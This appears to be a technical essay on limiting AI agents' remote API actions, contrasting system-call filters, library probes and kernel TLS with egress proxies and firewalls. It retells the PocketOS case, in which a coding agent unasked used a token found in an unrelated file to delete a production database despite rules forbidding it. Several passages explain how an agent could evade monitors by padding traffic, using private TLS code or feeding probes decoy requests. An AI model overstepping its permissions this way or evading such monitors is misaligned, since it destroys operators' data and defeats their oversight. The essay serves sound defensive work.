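# Agent actions through remote APIs: what system-call rules cannot see, and what proxies and gateways can guarantee

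## What the operating system sees when an agent calls a remote service

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, editing a file or calling a web service, and ordinary software carries them out. Some actions change only the machine the agent runs on. Others have an external effect, meaning a change somewhere else, such as a deleted cloud resource, a delivered message or a payment. Agents mostly produce external effects through remote APIs, the sets of operations that services offer to programs over the network. People who want to limit an agent often start with the operating system, since every program has to go through it to reach a file or the network. This works well for files but much less well for remote APIs, because very little of a request reaches the operating system in readable form.

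### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, told the story on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes before customers get them. It hit a credential mismatch and, without being asked, set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a disk in the cloud) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. This required an API token, a string of characters that a program sends to a service to prove it has permission to act. The agent found one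 in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token only to add and remove custom domains through Railway's command-line tool, and did not know that it also gave access to the rest of Railway's API.

The agent deleted the volume with a single call. It used curl, a common command-line program for web requests, to send a POST request to Railway's API. The token was in a header, and the body contained the operation, volumeDelete, and the volume's identifier. Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab prints the same command in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, so the two companies agree on what the agent sent. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Railway's API ran the deletion immediately, although a person deleting the same volume in Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it.

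The volume's backups also seemed to be gone, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to pick up their rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them, so Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage, with PocketOS working from the old backup until Railway recovered the data about two days after the deletion. Railway had kept disaster backups off site. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* for ABC News, reported Crane's account that the restoration took half an hour once Railway's chief executive stepped in.

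The sources disagree on the date of the deletion. Leib calls Sunday "the day after the initial incident", which would put it on Saturday, April 25. But Crane, posting that Saturday, wrote that it happened "yesterday afternoon", and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives April 24.

According to Crane, the agent carried out the deletion despite rules from both Cursor and PocketOS against running destructive commands, and he concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". A check that holds regardless of what the model decides has to sit outside the model, and the operating system of the agent's own machine is an obvious place for it. But the deletion happened remotely. On the agent's machine, a program called curl only opened an encrypted connection to a web server, sent a short message and received an answer.

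### What passes between a program and the kernel

The kernel is the part of the operating system that controls the disk and the network card. To use either, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel such as "open this file" or "write these bytes". Every system call has a number, which identifies its type, and a few arguments. Some arguments are plain numbers, and others are pointers, which give the location in the program's memory of something longer, such as a file path or a block of data.

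A system-call rule allows or denies system calls by their type and by what the kernel can see of their arguments. On Linux, a standard tool for this is seccomp, which runs a small filter before each call. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that the filter receives the call's number and raw arguments but may not follow pointers. Otherwise, a program might show the filter a harmless file name and swap in another before the kernel acted on it. Because of this restriction, a seccomp rule can forbid a program to write at all, or to write to a particular open file or connection, but cannot inspect what the program writes. The same documentation warns that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox".

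To use the network, a program asks the kernel for a socket, a kernel object for sending and receiving data. The kernel returns a small number that identifies the socket, and the program uses that number to read and write, much as it would with a file.

Most remote APIs send HTTP, the protocol of the web, through the socket. In its classic form, an HTTP request is a short text. It begins with a method, usually GET to fetch something, POST to submit something or DELETE to remove it, and a path, which names the thing concerned. Headers follow with further details, including the API token, and then an optional body with data. Services don't always follow these conventions. Railway's API uses GraphQL, where requests commonly all go to one path by POST and the body names the operation. The first line of the PocketOS request therefore did not show that it was a deletion.

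The TLS protocol encrypts and authenticates web traffic between a client and a server. The two sides first exchange messages, called the handshake, to agree on keys and let the client verify the server's identity. After that they encrypt the whole HTTP request: method, path, headers, token and body. A TLS library normally does this inside the program, before any bytes reach the kernel. OSSO's *viewing unencrypted traffic / ltrace / bpftrace*, a guide to debugging encrypted connections, dismisses tracing the network system calls as useless because the trace would contain only encrypted traffic. Linux can move the encryption into the kernel, but the program has to request this; otherwise the kernel receives only ciphertext.

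### Seven sample requests

The same seven requests will test every kind of check. They go to three invented services: a cloud host at api.cloud.example, a mail service at api.mail.example and a payment service at api.pay.example.

- **List volumes:** GET /v1/volumes, sent to the cloud host.
- **Delete the staging volume:** DELETE /v1/volumes/vol-7c1e, sent to the cloud host.
- **Delete the production volume:** DELETE /v1/volumes/vol-93ab, sent to the cloud host.
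- **Email a colleague:** POST /v1/messages, sent to the mail service, with a body addressed to ana@corp.example.
- **Email an outsider:** the same message, addressed to bob@else.example.
- **Pay $20:** POST /v1/payments, sent to the payment service, with a payee and the amount 20.
- **Pay $2,000:** the same payment with the amount 2000.

Of the seven requests, only listing the volumes has no external effect. A company might reasonably let its agent list volumes, delete the staging volume, write to colleagues and pay small bills, but want a person to approve the other three requests. A useful check must be able to distinguish these two groups.

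### Deleting the production volume, call by call

Suppose the agent sends the request to delete the production volume with an ordinary client such as curl. Without the calls that set options or wait for data, the trace looks roughly like this:

```
socket(datagram)                              = 5
connect(5, 10.0.0.2, port 53)
sendmmsg(5, "...api cloud example...")
recvfrom(5, "...203.0.113.10...")
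close(5)
socket(stream)                                = 5
connect(5, 203.0.113.10, port 443)
write(5, [first handshake message])
read(5, [server's handshake messages])
write(5, [end of handshake, encrypted])
write(5, [ciphertext], 151 bytes)
read(5, [ciphertext])
close(5)
```

The first five calls look up the server's address. The client sends the server's name to a name server on port 53 and gets back a numerical address. *Looking into curl* (2018) shows the same pattern in a real trace, where "safia" and "rocks", the two halves of the site's name, appear in plain text in the outgoing data. In that trace, curl sends two queries in one sendmmsg call, one for an IPv4 address and one for an IPv6 address. *what does getaddrinfo do* (2018) matches the same calls to the packets on the network, which are two queries and two replies. Ordinary name lookups are not encrypted, so a monitor that reads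 the data behind the pointers can learn that the agent is about to contact api.cloud.example, but not the reason.

Next the client opens a second socket and connects it to the server. OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, has a guide for writing a client that describes the same two steps, with 443 as the port. The kernel has the address and port because it makes the connection. A seccomp filter cannot read either one, because the program passes them through a pointer that the filter cannot follow. A rule about destinations therefore needs another mechanism in the kernel or on the network.

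The handshake follows. The log that curl printed in *tracing a request* shows the client's hello, the server's hello, the server's certificate, a proof that the server holds the matching key, and a closing message from each side, in that order. The client's hello usually contains the server's name in readable form, so the destination is visible a second time. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, encrypts everything after the server's hello.

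The client now sends the request. In the program's memory, the request is text that begins "DELETE /v1/volumes/vol-93ab", with the token a line or two below. The program passes this text to the TLS library, which encrypts it, and the kernel receives a write call with the socket number, a pointer to the ciphertext and its length. *Instrumenting Rust TLS with eBPF* (Sivko, 2026) describes both levels for OpenSSL, where the function SSL_write takes the plaintext and then makes a write call with the encrypted version. A seccomp filter cannot follow the pointer, and a monitor that could would find only 151 bytes that look random to anyone without the session's keys.

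The server's reply is also encrypted, including its status code, so the kernel cannot tell whether the server deleted the volume, refused the request, or received a mistyped path.

These steps happen quickly. In the web page request described in *tracing a request*, the lookup finished after 12 milliseconds, the connection was open after 34, the handshake ended after 71, and the first byte of the response arrived after 118.

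The sequence does vary. According to *chart* (2025), in which curl's lead developer explains how the program picks a host and a protocol, curl checks a cache of recent name lookups before it asks a name server, and information saved from an earlier transfer can make it use a different host name or version of HTTP. A client that still has a connection open can skip the lookup and the handshake and go straight to the encrypted write. One that uses HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol, sends datagrams instead of a stream. These variations depend on the client's settings, its earlier traffic and the state of the network, not on whether the path ends in the staging volume's identifier or the production volume's.

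Developers of monitoring tools for agents have had to work around encryption. *AgentSight* (2025) and *AgentLoupe* (2026) use eBPF, a facility for running small, pre-checked programs inside the Linux kernel, to watch system calls and record what an agent's processes do. Both also monitor TLS to get the content of the agent's traffic, and *AgentLoupe* places probes on the TLS libraries, where the text is still readable. This method depends on knowing the library. Sivko found it easy with OpenSSL but much less obvious with rustls, a TLS library written in Rust. An agent that can write and run its own code could also use an encryption library that the probes don't cover. The probes are therefore good for finding out what a cooperative program sent, but a weak basis for stopping an agent that sends its requests some other way.

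### The same act on a local disk

Deleting a file on the agent's own machine produces a very different trace. The step that matters is a single call:

```
unlinkat(current directory, "/srv/data/production.db", 0) = 0
```

When a program deletes a local file, the type of system call identifies the operation and the argument identifies the file. The program cannot encrypt either one, because the kernel must read both to delete the file.

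Seccomp can use only half of this. It can forbid every unlinkat call, but the path is behind a pointer. Landlock, another Linux mechanism, fills the gap. A program uses it to give up rights over files for itself and everything it starts, and the kernel applies the rules once it has worked out which file a call refers to. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), a paper on training agents that work through a command line, contains a compact example. For a process P and all its descendants, the sandbox in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* guarantees:

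- writes(P) ⊆ W
- reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R
- net(P) = ∅

W is the agent's workspace and R is a set of read-only paths (the paper uses a slightly different symbol). The process may read files, list directories and run programs under both R and W, but it may write, create and remove only under W. Such a rule can separate the staging database from the production database if they are in different directories, and it applies regardless of which program attempts the deletion or what led the model to attempt it.

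The third line, which covers the network, is much less fine-grained. The sandbox's file rules distinguish reading from removing and one directory from another, but its only network setting blocks all outside connections by cutting the process off from the machine's network. That works well for an agent that uses only local files, but it is useless for one that has to call api.cloud.example.

When the cloud host deletes a volume, some kernel in its data center probably receives a call with a readable operation and object. That kernel belongs to the provider, so the agent's operator cannot set rules on it.

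### The seven requests side by side

The table lists the system calls the client makes for each sample request after looking up the server's name. It omits the handshake's reads and writes, which are of the same kind for all seven requests. The last column gives the number of bytes in the write that carries the request, assuming HTTP/1.1 and TLS 1.3, a 40-character token, only the necessary headers, and the message text "Report attached" in both emails.

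| Request | System calls | Address and port | Bytes written |
|---|---|---|---|
| List volumes | socket, connect, write, read, close | 203.0.113.10, 443 | 139 |
| Delete the staging volume | socket, connect, write, read, close | 203.0.113.10, 443 | 151 |
| Delete the production volume | socket, connect, write, read, close | 203.0.113.10, 443 | 151 |
| Email a colleague | socket, connect, write, read, close | 203.0.113.20, 443 | 242 |
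| Email an outsider | socket, connect, write, read, close | 203.0.113.20, 443 | 242 |
| Pay $20 | socket, connect, write, read, close | 203.0.113.30, 443 | 213 |
| Pay $2,000 | socket, connect, write, read, close | 203.0.113.30, 443 | 215 |

The address is enough to tell the three services apart here because each has its own. Many real services share addresses, so an address that the agent needs for a legitimate service may also lead to a server under an attacker's control. For this reason, *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a tool for confining agents' code on Linux, calls rules about addresses and ports "necessary but not sufficient".

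The table omits timing because it varies between runs with the server's distance and load. A server may well take longer to answer a payment request than a listing request, but the delay is known only when the response arrives, and by then the server has usually carried out the request.

The two deletions are the same length in bytes, and so are the two emails. The larger payment is two bytes longer because of its two extra zeros, but a $20 payment to a payee whose name is two letters longer would also be 215 bytes.

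## Why system-call rules cannot tell one remote effect from another

The two volume deletions in the table look the same at the system-call level, and so do the two emails. When two requests match at that level, no system-call rule can permit one and block the other.

### The argument

The argument has three premises and covers every system-call rule, however complicated.

1. A rule bases its decision on an observation. If obs(x) is everything that reaches the rule when the agent makes request x, then the decision is rule(obs(x)), which is either "allow" or "deny".
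2. Requests x and y produce the same observation: obs(x) = obs(y).
3. The policy permits x and forbids y.

Premises 1 and 2 imply rule(obs(x)) = rule(obs(y)), so the rule either allows both requests or denies both. By premise 3, that decision is wrong for one of the requests.

Whether an agent deletes the staging volume or the production volume, the rule receives the same write call, with socket number 5 and a length of 151 bytes. The company wants to permit the staging deletion, but the rule cannot allow it without also allowing the production one. Even actions that differ much more can look the same at this level. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) points out that installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker both appear as a connection to some address on port 443.

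A rule that remembers earlier calls does no better. For such a rule, obs(x) is the whole trace up to the request. Suppose the agent lists the volumes, gets both identifiers back in one encrypted reply, and then deletes one of them. The trace is the same whichever volume it picks. Earlier calls sometimes contain a hint, such as the agent opening a file called production-cleanup.sh. A rule could act on that, but the agent can delete the production volume without opening the file.

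Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, apply an argument of the same form to finding unapproved AI agents on company laptops. Their "behavioural twins" are two programs that run the same processes and make the same pattern of connections, except that one connects to an AI model and the other to an unrelated service. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both the same way. In their test, with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 ordinary workloads, two behavioural rules flagged every twin as an agent. Canale and Soulis's own detector, which also uses the identity of the remote service, flagged none of them. Identifying the service would not distinguish the two volume deletions, because both go to the same service.

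Canale and Soulis call their version of the argument trivial, and the logic here is just as simple. If the argument has a weak point, it is premise 2.

### What encryption hides

Taken literally, premise 2 is false. TLS uses new keys for every connection, so even the same request sent twice produces different ciphertext. A monitor that could read the data behind the pointer would see different bytes for the two deletions, but it couldn't tell which bytes belong to which deletion.

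Cryptographers define this precisely with a game. A player chooses two messages of equal length. A referee picks one by a fair coin toss, encrypts it with a key the player does not have, and gives the player the ciphertext. The player then guesses which message was encrypted. In the full definition, the player may also ask for encryptions of other messages. The encryption is secure if no program that runs in feasible time can win noticeably more than half of the games. Encryptions of the two messages are then called computationally indistinguishable.

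Now suppose someone had a rule that could separate the two deletions. Let a be the probability that it denies the production deletion, and b the probability that it denies the staging deletion. This rule could play the game. The player submits the two requests as the two messages, passes the ciphertext to the rule, and guesses "production" whenever the rule says deny. The guess is right with probability

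½ + (a − b)/2.

A rule with a = 0.95 and b = 0.05 would win 95% of the games. It would break TLS, and anyone who can record network traffic could use it to tell other people's requests apart. If the encryption is secure, a − b is practically zero.

The rule makes two kinds of error. It allows a production deletion with probability 1 − a and blocks a staging deletion with probability b. These probabilities add up to 1 − (a − b), which is practically 1, so a rule that blocks 99% of production deletions also blocks about 99% of staging deletions. Randomizing the decision only lowers one error rate by raising the other.

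This result holds only if the two requests have the same length, the rule does not have the session's keys, and nothing else in the trace, such as the address, the timing or the earlier calls, depends on which request the agent is sending. Length matters because TLS does not hide it unless the sender adds padding. With an ordinary client, the two deletions and the two emails meet these conditions.

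The other requests differ in length, so a rule could tell some of them apart if the agent always used the same client with the same headers. It could allow writes of 139 bytes to the cloud host and deny longer ones, which would permit the listing and stop both deletions.

An agent that can write its own client can remove these differences. TLS 1.3 lets the sender add padding before encryption. If the agent pads every request so that each write is 256 bytes, only the address still varies among the seven requests, and the address reveals only the service. The 139-byte rule is a little harder to get around, because a deletion is already longer than that. But the agent could shorten the deletion by using HTTP/2, which compresses headers, and then pad it to 139 bytes.

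### Schneider: which policies a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to violate a policy. Schneider calls this class execution monitoring, and it includes firewalls and most operating-system mechanisms. A monitor that refuses the offending step instead of terminating the program has much the same limits.

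Schneider proves that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are policies stating that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, such a policy meets three conditions:

- Each execution complies or fails on its own, without reference to what the program might have done in other executions.
- Once an execution has violated the policy, no later step can make it compliant.
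- Every violation occurs after a finite number of steps.

Limits on which operations a program may perform on which objects meet all three conditions. A ban on information flow fails the first, because whether one value reveals another depends on what would have happened in other executions. A promise that every paying customer will eventually receive the service fails the last, because however long a customer has waited, the service might still come.

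"Never delete the production volume" is a safety property because a violation happens at a particular step and nothing the agent does later undoes it. The policy therefore passes Schneider's test, but a system-call rule still cannot enforce it. Passing the test is necessary for enforcement but not sufficient, and the test assumes that the monitor receives the steps the policy is about.

Schneider describes monitors as security automata. An automaton has a set of states and receives one input symbol for each step the program is about to take. It blocks the step if its current state has no transition for that symbol. Schneider's example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that allows everything and moves to a second state when the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending.

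The policy on volumes needs an automaton with only one state and a transition for every step except "delete vol-93ab". But the kernel never produces that symbol. It produces "write 151 bytes to socket 5" for deleting either volume and for any other request of that length. Schneider warns about this problem in translating an informal policy into an automaton. The file-reading automaton works only if its Send symbol covers every way of sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Schneider also calls operating-system abstractions a "coarse basis" for defining the minimum access that a program needs.

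A coarse vocabulary can still express policies that are stricter than the intended one. If every execution that satisfies policy P′ also satisfies P, then a monitor that enforces P′ also enforces P, but it may reject some executions that P accepts or, in the extreme case, reject every execution. One such stricter policy is "No connections to api.cloud.example". The kernel can enforce it with the right mechanism, and it protects the production volume, but it also blocks the listing and the staging deletion.

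Schneider's ban on sending after reading could also have applied to PocketOS, where the agent took the API token from an unrelated file shortly before the deletion. The kernel can detect a program opening a file, so a monitor could have cut off the agent's network access when it opened that one. But Crane would have had to know in advance that the file was dangerous. In the seven sample requests, the agent also needs its token for every legitimate call to the cloud host, so the same policy would block all of its work there.

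### Lin and Wonham: observability

Supervisory control, a branch of control theory, has a condition that fits the problem more closely. It deals with systems that change through discrete events, such as a machine starting or a message arriving. Ramadge and Wonham's survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, gives computer operating systems as one example. A supervisor monitors the events and disables some of them to keep the system within a specified behaviour. It can disable only the controllable events, and it receives only the observable ones.

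Lin and Wonham (1988), in *On observability of discrete-event systems*, asked when a supervisor with such a partial view can still do its job. Let K be the set of permitted sequences of events, and let P(s) be what is left of a sequence s after removing the unobservable events. K is observable if the following holds for any two permitted sequences s and t with P(s) = P(t), and for any controllable event e that can happen after both:

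K permits e after s if and only if K permits e after t.

In other words, if the supervisor cannot tell two histories apart, they must call for the same decision.

The policy on volumes fails this condition. Let s be the sequence in which the agent connects to the cloud host and composes the request to delete the staging volume. Let t be the same sequence with the production volume. The process composes and encrypts each request without a system call, so these steps are unobservable and P(s) = P(t). Let e be the write of 151 bytes, which can follow either sequence. The kernel can refuse the write, so e is controllable. The policy permits e after s and forbids it after t. K is therefore not observable, and no supervisor at the system-call interface can enforce exactly this policy, even though the kernel can stop either request.

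A program can test for observability when the system and the policy are both finite automata. The test in a lecture handout by Schmidt builds a third automaton that follows two permitted sequences at once, to find a pair that look alike but require different decisions. The work grows with |Y|²|X|, where |Y| is the number of states in the policy automaton and |X| is the number in the system automaton.

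If the policy fails the test, the designer must permit a smaller set of behaviours. There may be no single best choice, because two observable sets can combine into one that is not observable. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) addresses this with a stronger condition for which a largest acceptable set always exists. For the two volumes, the only way to rule out the production deletion is to rule out the staging deletion too.

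### Basin and colleagues: events that a monitor cannot prevent

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012; journal version 2013) extends Schneider's theory to cover actions that a monitor can observe but not prevent. It calls these actions "only-observable" and those the monitor can prevent "controllable". Its standard example of an only-observable action is a clock tick.

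Basin and colleagues compare two policies. The first forbids logging in for at least three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it by counting clock ticks and blocking logins until enough have passed. The second requires a delivery within three time units of every request. Although this is also a safety property, a monitor cannot enforce it because the violation happens at a clock tick, which the monitor can observe but not prevent.

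The same distinction applies to agents. The policy "No payment of $2,000 before a person approves it" is like the login policy. The approval is only observable, but the payment is controllable if the monitor can recognize it as a payment. The policy "The host must restore a wrongly deleted volume within 48 hours" sets a deadline, which no monitor on the agent's machine can enforce.

When an agent deletes a remote volume, the last action its own machine can control is the write that sends the request. The machine can neither observe nor control what the server does next. The kernel can observe the encrypted reply and even withhold it from the agent, but this does not restore the volume. A rule meant to prevent the deletion must therefore allow or block the write based only on ciphertext. The kernel also cannot replace the request with a harmless one. TLS authenticates what it encrypts, so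 the server would reject the message if the kernel changed even one byte without the session's keys.

Basin and colleagues assume that every action is visible to the monitor and that the policy refers only to such actions. A policy about particular volumes does not meet this assumption at the system-call interface. By the standard definitions, which their paper also gives, an enforcement mechanism is sound if it prevents every execution that violates the policy, and transparent if it never stops one that complies. A rule that allows both deletions is transparent but not sound, and a rule that denies both is sound but not transparent.

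### Reading the request inside the process

The obvious way to challenge premise 2 is to let the monitor observe more, for example through probes on the TLS library like AgentLoupe's. With the full text from a probe on OpenSSL's SSL_write function, a monitor can distinguish all seven sample requests, including the email recipients and payment amounts.

This helps a lot with programs that use the library in the normal way. An operator gets a readable log of what the agent sent, and a monitor that can stop the process before the library encrypts the text can also block a request. However, another thread might change the text after the probe has read it, which is the same problem that keeps seccomp from following pointers.

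An agent that can run its own code does not have to call the library. Encryption is arithmetic, which needs no system calls. The agent can load a private copy of OpenSSL without the probes, use a different library, or write the necessary parts of TLS in Python. In each case the probe receives nothing, and the kernel receives the usual write of 151 bytes. The agent can also encrypt the request a few characters at a time, so that the full text is never in memory for a scanner to find.

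An agent can evade a rule that blocks every encrypted write without a matching recent call to SSL_write. It sets up a dummy TLS session inside its own process, passes SSL_write a harmless request of the right length, discards the output and sends its own ciphertext. To catch this, the monitor would have to check that the outgoing bytes are an encryption of the text it was shown, which requires the session's keys. A proxy that decrypts traffic has such keys because it is one end of the connection.

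According to Schneider, a monitor's input must correspond to what the program really does, and the program must not be able to interfere with the monitor. Probes on a library inside the agent's process don't meet the first requirement, because the agent's code can avoid them and feed them false input.

Library probes could support a guarantee if the agent could start only a fixed set of programs that all used the monitored library and could not run new code. These limits rule out Python, shells with network features, compilers, and any approved program with a bug that lets the agent take it over. An agent that only sends prepared emails might still work under them, but a coding agent could hardly do its job.

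### Letting the kernel do the encryption

Kernel TLS is a Linux feature that moves encryption into the kernel. The program still carries out the handshake, then sets an option on the socket and gives the kernel the session's keys. After that, it writes its requests as plain text, and the kernel encrypts them before sending.

With kernel TLS, the write call for the production deletion points to text that begins "DELETE /v1/volumes/vol-93ab". A seccomp filter still cannot follow the pointer, but other code in the kernel can read the text and refuse to send it. Unlike a library probe, this check can apply to exactly the bytes the kernel is about to encrypt, so the agent cannot have one request checked and send another.

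But a program that encrypts its own data leaves the kernel encryption option off and sends its ciphertext through the socket as ordinary bytes. The kernel could refuse further traffic on port 443 from any program that does not switch the option on, but it would have to exempt the handshake, which the program carries out itself. In TLS 1.3, the client's last handshake message is encrypted and has the same outer label as an encrypted request. An agent with its own TLS code can therefore send the deletion right after the handshake and switch on kernel encryption afterwards, or never.

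A stricter kernel could limit the length and number of encrypted messages it accepts before the switch. It would also have to handle other ports and HTTP/3, which does not use an ordinary TLS stream. To guarantee that nothing gets past it unchecked, the kernel would need to perform the handshake itself and hold the keys from the start. It would then be acting as a TLS client on the agent's behalf rather than filtering system calls.

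### Inferring activity from sizes and timing

Encryption leaves the size, direction and timing of packets visible. Several research groups have measured what an observer can learn from these, and found that broad categories of activity can be identified well, but individual steps much less reliably.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system that records the encrypted traffic between a user and an agent, counts the packets and bytes in short time slices, and feeds the counts to a neural network. Different activities produce different patterns. Generating an image, for example, produces some text, then a pause, then a large burst of data. AgentPrint was 94.1% accurate at identifying which of five kinds of behaviour an agent was engaged in, and 86.7% accurate at identifying which of 50 agents the user was talking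 to.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges between users and language models, and 2,838 runs in which teams of agents worked on a shared task. Their classifiers identified which of ten models was in use with 97.7% accuracy, averaged over the models. They also identified which of six categories a prompt belonged to with 76.7% accuracy, and which of ten categories a team's task belonged to with up to 90.7% accuracy. In these tests the observer had access to labelled examples of every category and knew where each interaction began and ended.

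Both studies measured users' conversations with agents, or users' and agents' conversations with models, rather than agents' calls to services such as a cloud host. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) came closer by recording all the traffic of agents running on a client machine, in 3,114 runs of 20 tasks. They tested 13 existing classifiers at three levels of detail.

In the coarsest task, the classifiers had to tell malicious runs from harmless ones. All 13 reached at least 90% accuracy, but a classifier that called every run harmless would have scored 90.4%, because the test set contained 189 harmless runs and 20 malicious ones. Seven of the 13 caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. Four of them detected nearly all the attacks on web applications, which involve a lot of unusual network activity, but none of the runs in which the agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape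 a sandbox. The traffic from those runs resembles that of ordinary programming. A stronger classifier, Deep Fingerprinting, caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs and raised two false alarms.

The classifiers were less accurate at finer levels. They identified which of five scenarios a run belonged to with 43.1% to 72.7% accuracy. Eight of them also sorted individual steps into 47 groups, such as searching or creating code, with 35.5% to 46.2% accuracy. Even the distinctions between these groups are much coarser than the distinction between two volumes at the same host. Much of the information came from the agent's traffic with its model. When Li and colleagues retrained eight classifiers on the model calls alone, average accuracy at recognizing scenarios was 5.56 percentage points higher than with the full traffic.

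This kind of analysis can serve as an alarm for an operator. It might reveal that an agent that normally makes a few short requests has started to upload gigabytes or is scanning a website for weaknesses. But the accuracy figures come from agents that were not trying to disguise their traffic. Zhang and colleagues suggest that users protect their privacy by adding dummy packets, sending data in batches and reshaping traffic. An agent that runs its own code can use the same methods to hide its activity from its operator, though they slow it down and use more data.

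The requests for the two volume deletions have the same length and the agent sends them in the same way, so a system-call rule cannot use either feature to tell them apart. Any difference in the server's reply would come too late to prevent the deletion.

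## Egress proxies: making all traffic pass one point

System-call rules cannot tell the two volume deletions apart, but kernel rules can send both through an egress proxy, where a better check is possible. An egress proxy is a program outside the agent's reach through which the agent's outgoing traffic must pass. An operator who relies on one is claiming both coverage, meaning that everything the agent sends goes through the proxy, and judgement, meaning that the proxy allows the right requests and blocks the wrong ones. A proxy may have perfect coverage and still forward everything. Judgement is of little use until the operator has established coverage, because even excellent rules do nothing about a program that connects to the internet directly.

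### The reference monitor

The standard way to think about coverage comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, describes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

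- It is always invoked.
- It is tamper-proof.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The first requirement is now better known as complete mediation, which means that the system must check every access to every object for authority. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among its design principles.

Anderson adds that any program the operator exempts from the check becomes part of the security mechanism, so it too must be tamper-proof and small. Anderson's example is the Honeywell HIS 635, a computer whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. Programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. The operating system was therefore part of the security mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was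 far too large to test completely. Several teams had already broken into it.

### A rule that the kernel can enforce

The argument against system-call rules depended on two requests that look the same to the kernel but call for different decisions. The policy "connect only to the proxy" never produces such a pair. Every packet carries its destination address and port in readable form, because the network could not deliver it otherwise, and the decision depends on nothing else:

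allow(p) if and only if dst(p) = (proxy address, proxy port)

The two deletions still look identical, but the rule no longer has to tell them apart, because it lets both reach the proxy. Seccomp cannot read the address, but the kernel's firewall can apply the rule because it works on packets.

Many setups start by putting a proxy's address in environment variables such as HTTPS_PROXY. curl and most software libraries for web services read these variables and send their traffic to the proxy, but nothing forces a program to do so. In *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, simedw shows that a few lines of Python can bypass the proxy by opening a socket directly. A network without a default route to the internet, which the container software Docker offers as a setting, is better but does not block everything. On such a network, simedw found that Docker's own name server remained available,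 that the agent could connect to any open port on the proxy's container, and that it might also reach services on the host machine. IPv6 traffic needs its own firewall rules because rules written for IPv4 do not apply to it.

A sound design closes these gaps one at a time:

1. The operator gives the agent its own network namespace, a Linux feature that provides a group of processes with separate network devices, addresses and routes. Child processes inherit the namespace, so the agent cannot leave it by starting another program. A virtual machine provides the same separation and has its own kernel as well.
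2. The proxy runs outside, on the host, where the agent cannot stop it or change its settings. A virtual cable connects it to the namespace.
3. A firewall, also outside, drops all traffic by default. simedw's list of permitted destinations has exactly one entry, the proxy's address and port. The firewall also drops ICMP, the protocol behind the ping command, because programs can hide data in it.
4. A second rule covers traffic addressed to the host itself, which Linux handles separately from traffic that it forwards. simedw switches IPv6 off.
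5. The agent loses the ability to look up names. It finds the proxy's address in a local file, and the proxy looks up everything else.
6. The agent starts only after the rules are in place, and without the privilege to change them. The order matters because firewalls commonly accept packets on connections that are already open, as simedw's does, so a connection made too early could survive.

An operator can also add forced redirection, where the kernel rewrites the destination of each outgoing connection to the proxy's address, so that programs that ignore the environment variables keep working instead of failing.

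This setup guarantees that no packet leaves the agent's environment except to the proxy, assuming that the host is trustworthy, the isolation holds, and the operator has loaded the rules. If the proxy crashes, traffic stops. The environment variables can stay, since they help ordinary programs find the proxy, but the guarantee does not depend on them.

Anderson's third requirement is the hardest to meet. A person can read and test half a dozen firewall rules in an afternoon, but the Linux kernel that applies them has tens of millions of lines of code, and a bug in it could let the agent out of its namespace. A virtual machine helps because the agent's code interacts mainly with its own kernel and would also have to break through the machine's boundary. The proxy is also a large program, and Tuttle (2026) acknowledges in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that proxies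 and similar network boundaries have failed.

### Redirecting traffic or removing every other route

GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a firewall for agents that run in GitHub's automated workflows. To keep programs working, rules inside the agent's container redirect web traffic to the Squid proxy, and the container then gives up the privilege to change those rules. The guarantee comes from rules on the host, which drop any traffic not going to Squid or an approved name server. If the container's rules fail to load, the agent's web traffic is sent out directly and the host drops it.

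The only failure GitHub lists that would open the network is someone with full administrator rights on the host deleting the outer rules. GitHub accepts this risk because such a person could already read the secrets and change the code on that machine.

The cloud company Vercel puts both functions on the host. Its sandboxes are small virtual machines, and Tuttle explains that the host redirects all their outgoing TCP connections and name lookups through a firewall, whatever the settings inside. Even an agent with full administrator rights in its virtual machine cannot tamper with the firewall.

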